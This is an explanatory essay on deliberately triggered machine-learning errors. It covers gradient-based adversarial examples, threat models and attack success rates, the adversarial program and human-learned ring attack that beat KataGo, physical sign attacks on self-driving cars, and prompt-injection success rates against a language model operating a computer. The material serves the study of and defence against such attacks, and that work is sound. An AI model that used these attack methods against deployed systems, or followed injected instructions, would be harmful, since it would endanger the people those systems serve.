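# Deliberately triggered machine errors and the case for stricter reliability standards

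## What does it mean to trigger a machine's errors on purpose, and what argument rests on it?

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. They now steer cars, filter email, check identities and rank applicants. Their makers usually measure reliability by how often they make mistakes, such as the share of wrong answers on a test set or the number of crashes per million miles. These figures cover accidental mistakes. People can also cause mistakes deliberately by changing a system's input, and computer scientists have studied how since the late 1980s. Some people argue from this work that a machine with the same accident record as a person may still be riskier, and that society should therefore hold it to a stricter standard.

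Suppose that a human driver and a self-driving car each miss one stop sign in every 100,000. The driver was fiddling with the radio; low sun had washed out the car's camera image. Neither miss is likely to happen again at the same junction the next day. Now someone sticks a few pieces of tape on one sign, in a pattern worked out beforehand. Human drivers see a stop sign with tape on it, and stop. The car's software takes it for a speed limit sign, and so does the software of every other car of that model that comes past, until somebody cleans the sign. (Researchers have fooled sign-reading software this way in tests; whether it works on cars in the showroom is a separate matter.)

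Neither party's *average error rate* has changed, meaning the share of decisions a system gets wrong on inputs that arise in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause errors. The driver and the car differ in *exploitability*, which is how readily someone who wants a particular error can produce it, given a stated level of knowledge, access and effort.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

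The taped sign is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err, often in a way that people barely notice or would not be misled by. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. The researchers took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would change its answer. The changes they found were hardly visible, yet the network recognised none of the altered images, while it still recognised 51% of images under heavy random noise. Random sampling seldom finds the small "pockets" around ordinary images where these failures occur, so a tester could distort images at random for a long time and conclude that the network was fairly robust.

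Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to attacks. They also credit a second group, Biggio and colleagues, with independently finding much the same method in 2013. The spam filters were simple programs, though, while the networks of 2013 were among the best image classifiers anyone had built.

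A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation and offered an explanation of why it works. Take the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is high or low. An attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The best move is to raise every pixel whose weight is positive and lower every pixel whose weight is negative, so that all the changes push the total the same way. If the image has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by

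εmn.

No pixel changes by more than ε, but the shift in the weighted total grows with the number of pixels. An image of a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, has 784 pixels. If ε is 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink, the total shifts by 196m, where m is the average size of the weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by about 7m if all the weights are equally large.

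Deep networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and his co-authors guessed that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their method computes, for each pixel, which direction of change would increase the network's error, and then moves every pixel one step that way:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters, J the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and η the change to add to the image. A simple classifier that told 3s from 7s was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. A stronger network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. In a demonstration on a colour photograph, a step of 0.007 was enough to cause an error, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

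In the digit results, a change of a quarter of the scale is plain to see, but according to the paper, people still read the digits without difficulty. The change doesn't have to be invisible to produce an adversarial example. To Goodfellow and colleagues, the results suggested that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels, but had built a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on natural data.

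Researchers still disagree about the cause. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do predict the label but don't correspond to anything people perceive. Theorists are still studying the problem, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates (convolutional networks are a type widely used for images). An introductory brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people cannot always intuit which inputs a model will treat as meaningfully different. So whatever the cause, an engineer can't list the dangerous inputs by looking at them.

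### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

How exploitable a system is depends on who is trying to exploit it. Security researchers therefore specify a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. For the stop sign, the threat model might describe an attacker who wants cars to drive through the junction and owns a car of the same model, but has never seen its software. This attacker can reach the sign but not the target cars, and has a roll of tape and a free evening.

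The methods available to an attacker depend heavily on what they know about the target model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's internal workings, which the gradient calculation above requires. Few real attackers know that much, and Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the strongest possible opponent. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can often submit inputs and observe the outputs; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker develops the alteration on their own model and then uses it on a target whose workings are unknown, without first trying inputs on that target. This often succeeds, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

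In the digit experiments, attacks were less than half as effective when the images were computed on a network other than the target. Images computed on the target itself produced errors 89.4% of the time. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed the images on a differently trained network and transferred them, the error rate was 40.9%, still far above the roughly 1% that this kind of network made on ordinary digits.

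Percentages like these are closely related to the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the intended error under a stated threat model and definition of success. The rate depends on both. For example, making a car read a stop sign as anything else is easier than making it read "speed limit 80", so the same attack can have two different success rates. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the tester's attacks were weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports cases of the latter, in which models that had looked robust did much worse once the researchers designed attacks to suit them.

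Outside the laboratory, attackers seldom use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and attackers had made most of them by cropping, masking or blurring images. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some by people in masks. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, but some did. Federal prosecutors say a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

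### Accidents and opponents

Engineers have long treated accidents and attacks as separate problems. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with aviation in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Aviation safety covers maintenance standards and operating procedures, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, and each has its own experts and rules.

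The two fields also reason differently about numbers. Accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so a safety engineer with enough data can estimate how often a part will fail and decide whether that is rare enough. An opponent ruins the estimate. A fault that chance would trigger once in a million times is, to an attacker who controls the trigger, a fault that occurs every time. The opponent also adapts: if the manufacturer closes one route, the attacker looks for another, and past frequencies are little help in predicting which. Security engineers therefore tend to ask for the worst outcome that a given attacker could bring about, and they treat a single working attack as a serious mark against a defence. (How the two kinds of risk look when written as formulas is a subject of its own.)

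Institutions that handle safety well can miss security. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices when, in 2014, it had to issue separate guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama language models. The report uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to attacks on the model. Word counts are a crude measure, but the gap is unlikely to be chance. Language may add to the confusion in international talks, since Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas.

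### The argument

The case for holding machines to a stricter standard puts these pieces together:

1. People measure a machine's reliability on ordinary inputs, the ones that turn up when nobody is trying to cause an error.
2. An opponent can choose other inputs, including ones that would almost never turn up on their own.
3. An opponent cannot make people fail as cheaply, as repeatedly or as widely.
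4. So a person and a machine with equal average error rates can pose unequal risks, and the averages hide the difference.
5. So machines should meet a stricter standard than the one that people meet.

Premise 1 describes a habit that testers could change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats resistance to attack as a measure of progress that is separate from ordinary performance and that developers have to look for deliberately. Premise 2 rests on experiments like those with the digits. It matters in practice only if somebody wants the error, which the same guide predicts will happen wherever people stand to gain from a system's misbehaviour.

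Premise 3 compares machines with people in three ways. "Cheaply" refers to how little effort each error takes. "Repeatedly" means that the same trick keeps working on the same target, as the tape does on the car. "Widely" means that the trick works across copies, because ten thousand cars with the same software share its blind spots, while human drivers' blind spots differ. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes the gap between people and machines in adversarial robustness as very large. Swindlers and conjurors also fool people, so the difference has to be one of degree.

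Step 4 does not follow from the premises above it alone, because the extra risk also depends on how often people attack the machine and how much harm a successful attack does. A machine that nobody has reason to attack may pose no extra risk. Step 5 moves from a claim about risk to a claim about what someone should require. A person could accept every step through step 4 and still prefer to prosecute people who tamper with signs, or to inspect the signs more often.

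### Three meanings of "stricter"

The conclusion also leaves open what the stricter standard would consist of. Writers on the subject use "standard" for at least three different demands, and a set of German rules for self-driving cars touches on all of them. The rules appear in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, engineers, philosophers and industry figures appointed by the federal transport minister.

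One demand is for a lower average error rate. Under the commission's second rule, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving. A stricter rule could require, for example, at most a tenth of the human crash rate. The regulator checks either standard by counting what happens on ordinary roads.

Another argument is for a *robustness requirement*, under which the system must keep working despite deliberate manipulation, separate from any limit on its average error rate. The commission's fourteenth rule comes close to this. Under that rule, automated driving is acceptable only to the extent that conceivable attacks, on the computer system or through its innate weaknesses, would not do enough harm to permanently destroy public confidence in road transport. That standard depends on the public's reaction. To make it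 testable, a regulator would have to specify a threat model and a maximum attack success rate.

The remaining demand limits where people may use the system. The commission's fifth rule lists confining automated cars to controllable traffic environments as one way to prevent critical situations. Such a limit reduces the opportunities to attack the software, or the harm a successful attack can do, without changing the software itself.

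A manufacturer can meet one of these demands and fail another. Better night vision might halve a car's average error rate but leave it just as easy to fool with tape. A shuttle on a fenced route might be safe enough with software that nobody would allow on a motorway. The demands can also conflict. Vassilev and colleagues report that training a model to resist adversarial examples usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a rule requiring robustness could raise the average error rate.

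## Why can an average error rate mislead when someone chooses the inputs?

An average error rate describes how a machine does on a particular mix of inputs, and it predicts next year's errors only if next year's mix is much the same, which statisticians call the stationarity assumption. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that this assumption fails once an adversary chooses some of the inputs. They built eight spam filters that did about equally well on ordinary email, then simulated a spammer who knew how each filter worked and could add harmless words to a message or disguise suspicious ones. The filters got worse at very different speeds, and their scores on ordinary email didn't predict which would last longest. The weakest let all the spam through after about 30 changed words, and the strongest after about 50.

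### Adding attacks to the average

Biggio and his co-authors treat the inputs that a machine meets in service as a mixture of ordinary ones and attacked ones, and a formula for the total error rate follows from that. Let e be the ordinary error rate, q the share of decisions that someone attacks, and s the attack success rate. The machine gets a share e of the untouched decisions wrong and a share s of the attacked ones, so its total error rate is

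(1 − q)e + qs.

A person doing the same job has an ordinary error rate e_h, and the same attacks succeed on that person at a rate s_h. The person's total is

(1 − q)e_h + qs_h.

Suppose the machine is better on ordinary inputs (e is below e_h) but worse under attack (s is above s_h). The totals are equal when q(s − s_h) = (1 − q)(e_h − e), which rearranges to

q = (e_h − e) / ((s − s_h) + (e_h − e)).

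The machine makes fewer errors than the person until attackers affect more than a certain share of decisions, beyond which it makes more.

Suppose a machine errs once in 100,000 ordinary decisions and a person once in 20,000, so the machine is five times as reliable. Suppose also that attacks on the machine work half the time, while attacks on the person don't change the person's error rate. The second assumption is generous to the person, since people fall for tricks too. The break-even share of attacked decisions, at which the two err equally often, is then 0.00004 / 0.49999, or about 1 in 12,500.

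| Share of decisions attacked | Machine's errors per million | Person's errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.5 | 50 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 510 | 50 |

If the manufacturer eliminates the machine's ordinary errors, the break-even share rises only from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 10,000. If it instead leaves ordinary errors unchanged and cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 5%, the break-even share rises to 1 in 1,250. So once a machine's ordinary error rate is low, a tighter limit on that rate does very little to protect against attacks.

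The gap between e and s can be wide in real systems. Biggio and colleagues took recorded match scores from 517 people and modelled a system that checks a face and a fingerprint together. At a typical setting, it wrongly accepted one impostor in 1,000. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. The researchers say that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. On those figures, the system's false acceptance rate would double if one impostor in 700 had a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint. Some engineers already do this kind of calculation routinely. *t-DCF* (2018), a cost measure for systems that recognise speakers by voice, gives fake voices their own probability alongside ordinary callers.

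### Retries, bad moments and copies

The formula treats each attack as a single try, but an attacker who fails can often try again. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and about a 98% chance in 392. Published attack success rates are often based on different numbers of tries, which makes them hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to a medical trial that compares one group's two-year survival with another group's three-year survival.

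Repeated attempts are seldom independent in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attempts to make language models break their rules, warns that the formula need not hold when attackers adapt or when some targets are harder than others. Test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, show how far off the formula can be. The attack was a *prompt injection*, which is text placed in material the model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. Presumably some targets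 were much easier to attack than others. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. Persistence clearly helps the attacker, but testers have to measure how much. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, likewise suggest testing attacks over several attempts. In their own experiments, repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools.

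Attackers also choose when to act. A car that misses a stop sign by accident will often do so at an empty junction, where nothing happens, but someone who wants a crash will put tape on the sign at a busy one. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who acts only on days when the odds of success are above some threshold. A more patient attacker has a higher success rate, so s depends on the attacker as well as the machine.

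An error under attack may also do more damage than an ordinary one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, assign separate costs to the two kinds of error and use loans as an example. If a bank's software wrongly approves an honest applicant, the bank may get its money back, if necessary through the courts, but a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. They think the costs could differ by orders of magnitude. If an error under attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the invented example, measured by harm, would fall from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 1.25 million.

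Then there are the copies. Imagine 10,000 drivers who each have a separate 5% chance of misreading a certain sign. About 500 of them will misread it, give or take a few dozen. Now imagine 10,000 cars with identical software, and a 5% chance that the software contains a flaw that the sign triggers. The expected number of misreadings is still 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. An average can't tell these two situations apart. (Frequent retraining shortens the time for which an attacker can use such a flaw, as Raff and his co-authors note.)

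### How often will anyone attack?

All this matters little if q is close to zero. Unlike the failure rate of a brake pad, q depends on what people want and what they expect to happen to them. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, work out when an attack is worth an attacker's while. Suppose each attempt costs C, a success brings in G, and a failure costs a further L, for instance in fines. The attack pays on average if

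s > (C + L) / (G + L).

In an invented example, an attack costs 10 to attempt and gains the attacker 1,000 if it succeeds. If failure carries no penalty, the attack is worth trying when it works more than 1% of the time. A penalty of 10,000 for failure raises that threshold to 91%. Samsinger and colleagues expect that penalties are usually negligible at present, and that a rational attacker with any real chance of success will therefore always attack.

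That attacker may still reach only a few of the inputs, perhaps 1% by their estimate. They compared an ordinary image classifier, which got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right, with a hardened version that got 87.3%. The ordinary one made fewer errors overall unless attackers altered more than about 17% of the pictures. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is often false, as the loan example shows.

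Raff and colleagues are more sceptical and put q near zero for many businesses, because criminals have easier options. Someone who can get into a hospital's systems to alter the pixels of a scan could simply change the patient's record. Malware authors can hide their programs with off-the-shelf packing tools and don't need machine learning. But Raff and colleagues do consider some attacks realistic. The antivirus program Cylance ran on home computers, so anyone could reverse-engineer it, and researchers found that pasting in text from its list of trusted software made malicious files look harmless. Their argument also depends on the easier crimes staying easy, since altering scans becomes more attractive if hospitals lock down their records.

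They recommend auditing a random sample of decisions to put an upper limit on q, the share of decisions that attackers target. To be 95% confident that attackers target fewer than 1 decision in 12,500, an auditor would have to check about 37,500 decisions and find no attacks. The auditor would also have to recognise any attack in the sample, and the result would apply only to the period sampled.

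Rios and Rios Insua describe a years-long dispute among terrorism analysts over whether anyone can estimate a number like q in the usual way. Ezell and colleagues defend the US Department of Homeland Security's practice of multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage. They see no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of an earthquake. Brown and Cox reply that earthquakes don't react to risk assessments. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker, knowing the ranking, avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks rated most likely then have a probability of zero. In another of their examples, the probability that an attacker chooses a particular target is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker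 can find out beforehand, and the defender doesn't know which value applies.

I find no flaw in that reply, but it applies with most force to a few determined planners.

 For commonplace fraud, which thousands of people attempt independently, past frequencies are a better guide, and card companies rely on them.

### The worst case as a safety figure

If nobody can estimate q, a tester can leave it out and measure the worst case. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, propose treating the error rate under attack as an upper bound on a system's failure rate and the ordinary error rate as a lower bound, partly for practical reasons. They say international safety standards allow about one life-threatening failure per billion seconds (roughly 32 years). Confirming such rates by counting ordinary mistakes would take between ten million and a trillion test images,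 whereas their attacks needed only 100.

Researchers ran hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences against two image classifiers: a version of ResNet, a widely used network design, on small colour photographs, and a simpler network on handwritten digits. Under attack, there were roughly 100 failures per second of computing time for the photographs and 0.1 for the digits. They roughly estimated the ordinary rate from test accuracy at 0.0001 failures per second. Every ResNet configuration they tested failed the safety standards by a wide margin.

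The ordinary error rate is already 100,000 times too high, so these networks would have failed even without attacks. Measuring failures over time is also awkward because, as Meyers and colleagues acknowledge, a faster processor would raise the same model's failure rate by making it misread more pictures each second. The rate also counts misread pictures, which do not always cause accidents.

Even an exact upper bound can be far above the actual error rate. In the formula, the total error rate equals the rate under attack when q is 1, meaning that someone attacks every decision, and the ordinary rate when q is 0. For the invented machine, those bounds are 500,000 and 10 errors per million decisions. If attackers touch one decision in a million, the actual rate is 10.5, close to the lower bound. A buyer who looked only at the upper bound would reject this machine, although it makes about a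 fifth as many errors as a person. Looking only at the lower bound, the buyer would never notice if attacks became common. To estimate the risk, the buyer needs both rates, q, and how much harm each kind of error does.

Meyers and colleagues argue that the bound is relevant even without attackers, since dust or lens flare could have the same effect as an attack. Such accidents are possible but probably rare. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, heavy random noise did far less damage than tiny deliberate changes. The bound may also be too low, since none of the attacks is provably the strongest possible.

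A worst case therefore needs a threat model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds the attacker's limits into the mathematics. Let P be the normal probabilities of different amounts of harm, and Q the probabilities after an attacker has interfered. The attacker looks for the Q that maximises

(expected harm under Q) − D(Q‖P)/δ,

where D measures how far Q departs from P, and δ is the attacker's budget. With a tiny budget, any interference costs too much, and the worst case shrinks to the ordinary average. With an unlimited budget, it grows to the most harmful outcome possible. For the taped stop sign, the budget is a roll of tape and a free evening, and the worst case worth testing is whatever an attacker can do with those.

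## Can a system outplay the best humans and still be beaten at will?

A machine that makes a fifth as many ordinary errors as a person can still do worse than that person once attacks become common. This may be true only of middling machines. A system far better than any human might leave an opponent nothing to exploit. The board game Go is a good test because every game has a clear winner and ratings measure players' strength.

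In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. If the opponent fills the last of those points, they capture the group and remove it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to examine how the game might continue. Training adjusts the network to imitate the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winners better, so the next games are stronger. Users choose how many positions KataGo examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate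 that the best KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human once it examined more than about 128 positions per move. At 512 positions, they put it more than 600 rating points above the world's top player, which corresponds to winning roughly 98% of games.

### A program that only beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games, and it learned only from its own side of each game. To plan a move, it ran KataGo's network to predict the reply. The threat model therefore lies between white-box and black-box, because the attacker can run the network on any position but can't read its internal parameters. The program started from random play and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early,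 weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the program improved.

The first attempt relied on a trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The program was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the program lost all 1,000 test games.

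They trained a new program against the patched KataGo. This took 14% of KataGo's own training effort, or about six years of work for a single data-centre graphics chip. It found a different weakness, which also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by the attacking program |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
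| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

More search helps KataGo, although the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, since there were only 50 games at each of the two highest settings. It is also slow, as examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers picked five positions in which KataGo had gone wrong and let it examine a billion positions for each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

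### The ring

The attacking program plays badly from the start and lets KataGo take most of the board. Early on, it places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the program surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The program then captures the whole ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

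Wu has suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the empty points around it, and it seems to do this by passing information along the stones. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network counts the same points again. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself is the problem. When they broke a ring by altering a stone or two, in positions where this hardly affected the game, many versions of KataGo judged the new board very differently from the original.

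KataGo was bound to have some weakness, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game with around 10¹⁷² possible positions. But enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this one. Rings are rare in normal play, so people had little chance to notice the weakness.

The attacking program plays badly against humans. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It gives away most of the board, and a person whose ring of stones is in danger saves it. The program was still predicting its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo, which probably hurt its results, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have won it many more games.

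Amateurs beat the program, the program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. A rating system gives each player one number and predicts that the player with the higher number will usually win, so no set of ratings can fit all four results. KataGo's rating summarises its games against ordinary opponents well enough, but it is useless for predicting its games against this program.

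### From the program to a person

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, which was based on KataGo and run by somebody else. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several leading Go programs.

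The attacking program did less well against software it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play above human level. Even these few wins are remarkable for a beginner-level player, because the best humans almost never beat either program. But Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, which examined up to 100,000 positions per move. He could adapt the general idea to a new opponent, whereas the attacking program kept choosing moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo. A low success rate for an automatic transfer attack may therefore understate what a person could do with the same discovery.

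### Three attempts at a repair

Go should be an easy place to fix such a problem because the programs are already far stronger than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

Wu had already begun the first in December 2022, when he started a small fraction of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original attacking program won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues trained their program further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still using a ring but in a different part of the board. As Wu added more examples, Tseng and colleagues found new variants. Their attack on the December 2023 network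 won 65% of games at the same setting, and a later one, with a larger ring, won 75% against the May 2024 network.

The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents that. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but failed when it searched much more.

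For the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, trained a new attacker against the result, and continued for nine rounds. The final network beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a ninth attacker, which it had not been trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 positions. Two other new attackers won more than 80% at 512 positions but at most 5% at 4,096, so the repairs made attacks harder to find. The repaired network was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the KataGo network it had started from.

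The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, and Wu thought this might explain the miscounting. The researchers trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals. The original attacking program, without any adaptation, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 positions per move. After further training, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 positions per move.

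| Defended network | Positions examined per move | New attack's win rate | Attacker's training effort, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, with ring positions in training | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the researchers trained the transformer only briefly and included the compute used for the original attacking program. The extra training against the transformer alone took 409 chip-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer.

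Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since both types of network have it. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which never exploits the mistake. More self-play may even make the weakness worse. The transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original attack as they grew stronger.

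The results also show that fixing one attack at a time is slow because finding new attacks takes far more computing time than training a system to resist them. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 5,114 chip-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. The successive rings look like minor variations to the researchers, and a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest, but the networks seem to learn each variation separately.

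No published tests seem to cover KataGo networks later than May 2024. Wu's training run was still going then, so current versions may resist more of these attacks. Another group's 2024 design, which mixes convolutional and transformer parts, did better on ring positions but was still vulnerable.

### How far the lesson reaches

KataGo shows that high average skill doesn't rule out failures that an opponent can find, though it doesn't prove that every highly skilled system has them. All the programs in these experiments learned in much the same way, and Tseng and colleagues point to methods from poker and the board game Stratego that might produce players that are harder to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research institute FAR.AI, also concedes that results in Go may not generalise, but says that the team behind the KataGo attack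 chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. A Go program trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to win, whereas an image classifier usually trains on pictures that nobody has tampered with.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that compares the machine directly with people. They call a system "human-robust" if there is no moment when a person of ordinary skill could take over and deliberately and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended networks meets this standard, since even an amateur could have saved the stones. The standard doesn't measure how hard the attack was to find, so the researchers also measure how much computing an attacker needs.

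In other respects, Go systems are unusually easy to attack. The program played about a million games against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A system that kept learning during the attack would be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a defence, though they didn't test it. But an attacker who can get a copy of the software can practise in private. Pelrine learned from games against one copy of KataGo and then beat a stranger's bot.

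An attacker who loses at Go can also simply start another game, whereas someone who tampers with road signs risks arrest. The Go attacker chooses half the moves in a game that may last 200 moves or more. The ring attacks won only on boards of about 11 by 11 or larger, perhaps because smaller boards are easier to play nearly perfectly, although the attackers had also practised less on them.

Finally, nobody else is at the board to intervene. A passenger can shout when a car fails to stop at a stop sign, and an amateur watching KataGo could have pointed out the ring. But a bystander would have to be watching at the right moment without any prompting from the machine, because KataGo still estimated its chance of winning at over 99%.

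## How do altered signs and projected patterns deceive a car's sensors?

The program that beat KataGo could put a stone on almost any empty point, and KataGo always received the exact board position. Misleading a car is harder. An attacker usually can't reach the car's software or cameras, so they have to change something in the street, such as a sign, a poster or the light falling on either. Researchers call this a *physical attack*. The change has to work on a moving camera in whatever weather there is.

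### From the sensor to the brakes

Self-driving cars use up to three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record shapes and colours. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to thousands of points around the car. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works in fog.

Software turns these measurements into driving in several stages. A detector draws a box around each object in a camera image, and a classifier names the object, although many networks do both at once. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a momentary glitch doesn't make the software add or lose a pedestrian. A planner then chooses a speed and a path, and a controller works the brakes and steering.

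A physical attack enters at the sensor, and every later stage works from that input. If the classifier reports a speed limit where there is a stop sign, even a faultless planner will drive through the junction. Later stages can catch some mistakes, since a tracker may discard a reading that flickers and lidar measurements may conflict with a camera's estimate of distance. But lidar and radar can't normally read the number on a sign, so the only other check is often a map, which may be out of date. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, which sorts 21 papers on self-driving vehicles, traces how failures spread from the altered input to the whole vehicle, while an experiment on a classifier alone tests only the first part of that process.

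Attackers can aim for different errors. A *hiding attack* makes a real sign or object go undetected, and an *appearing attack* makes the system detect one that isn't there. An attacker can also leave the sign detectable but make the software misread it, either as anything else or as one particular sign. (Signs with written commands work differently, because the machine reads the words correctly and then obeys them.)

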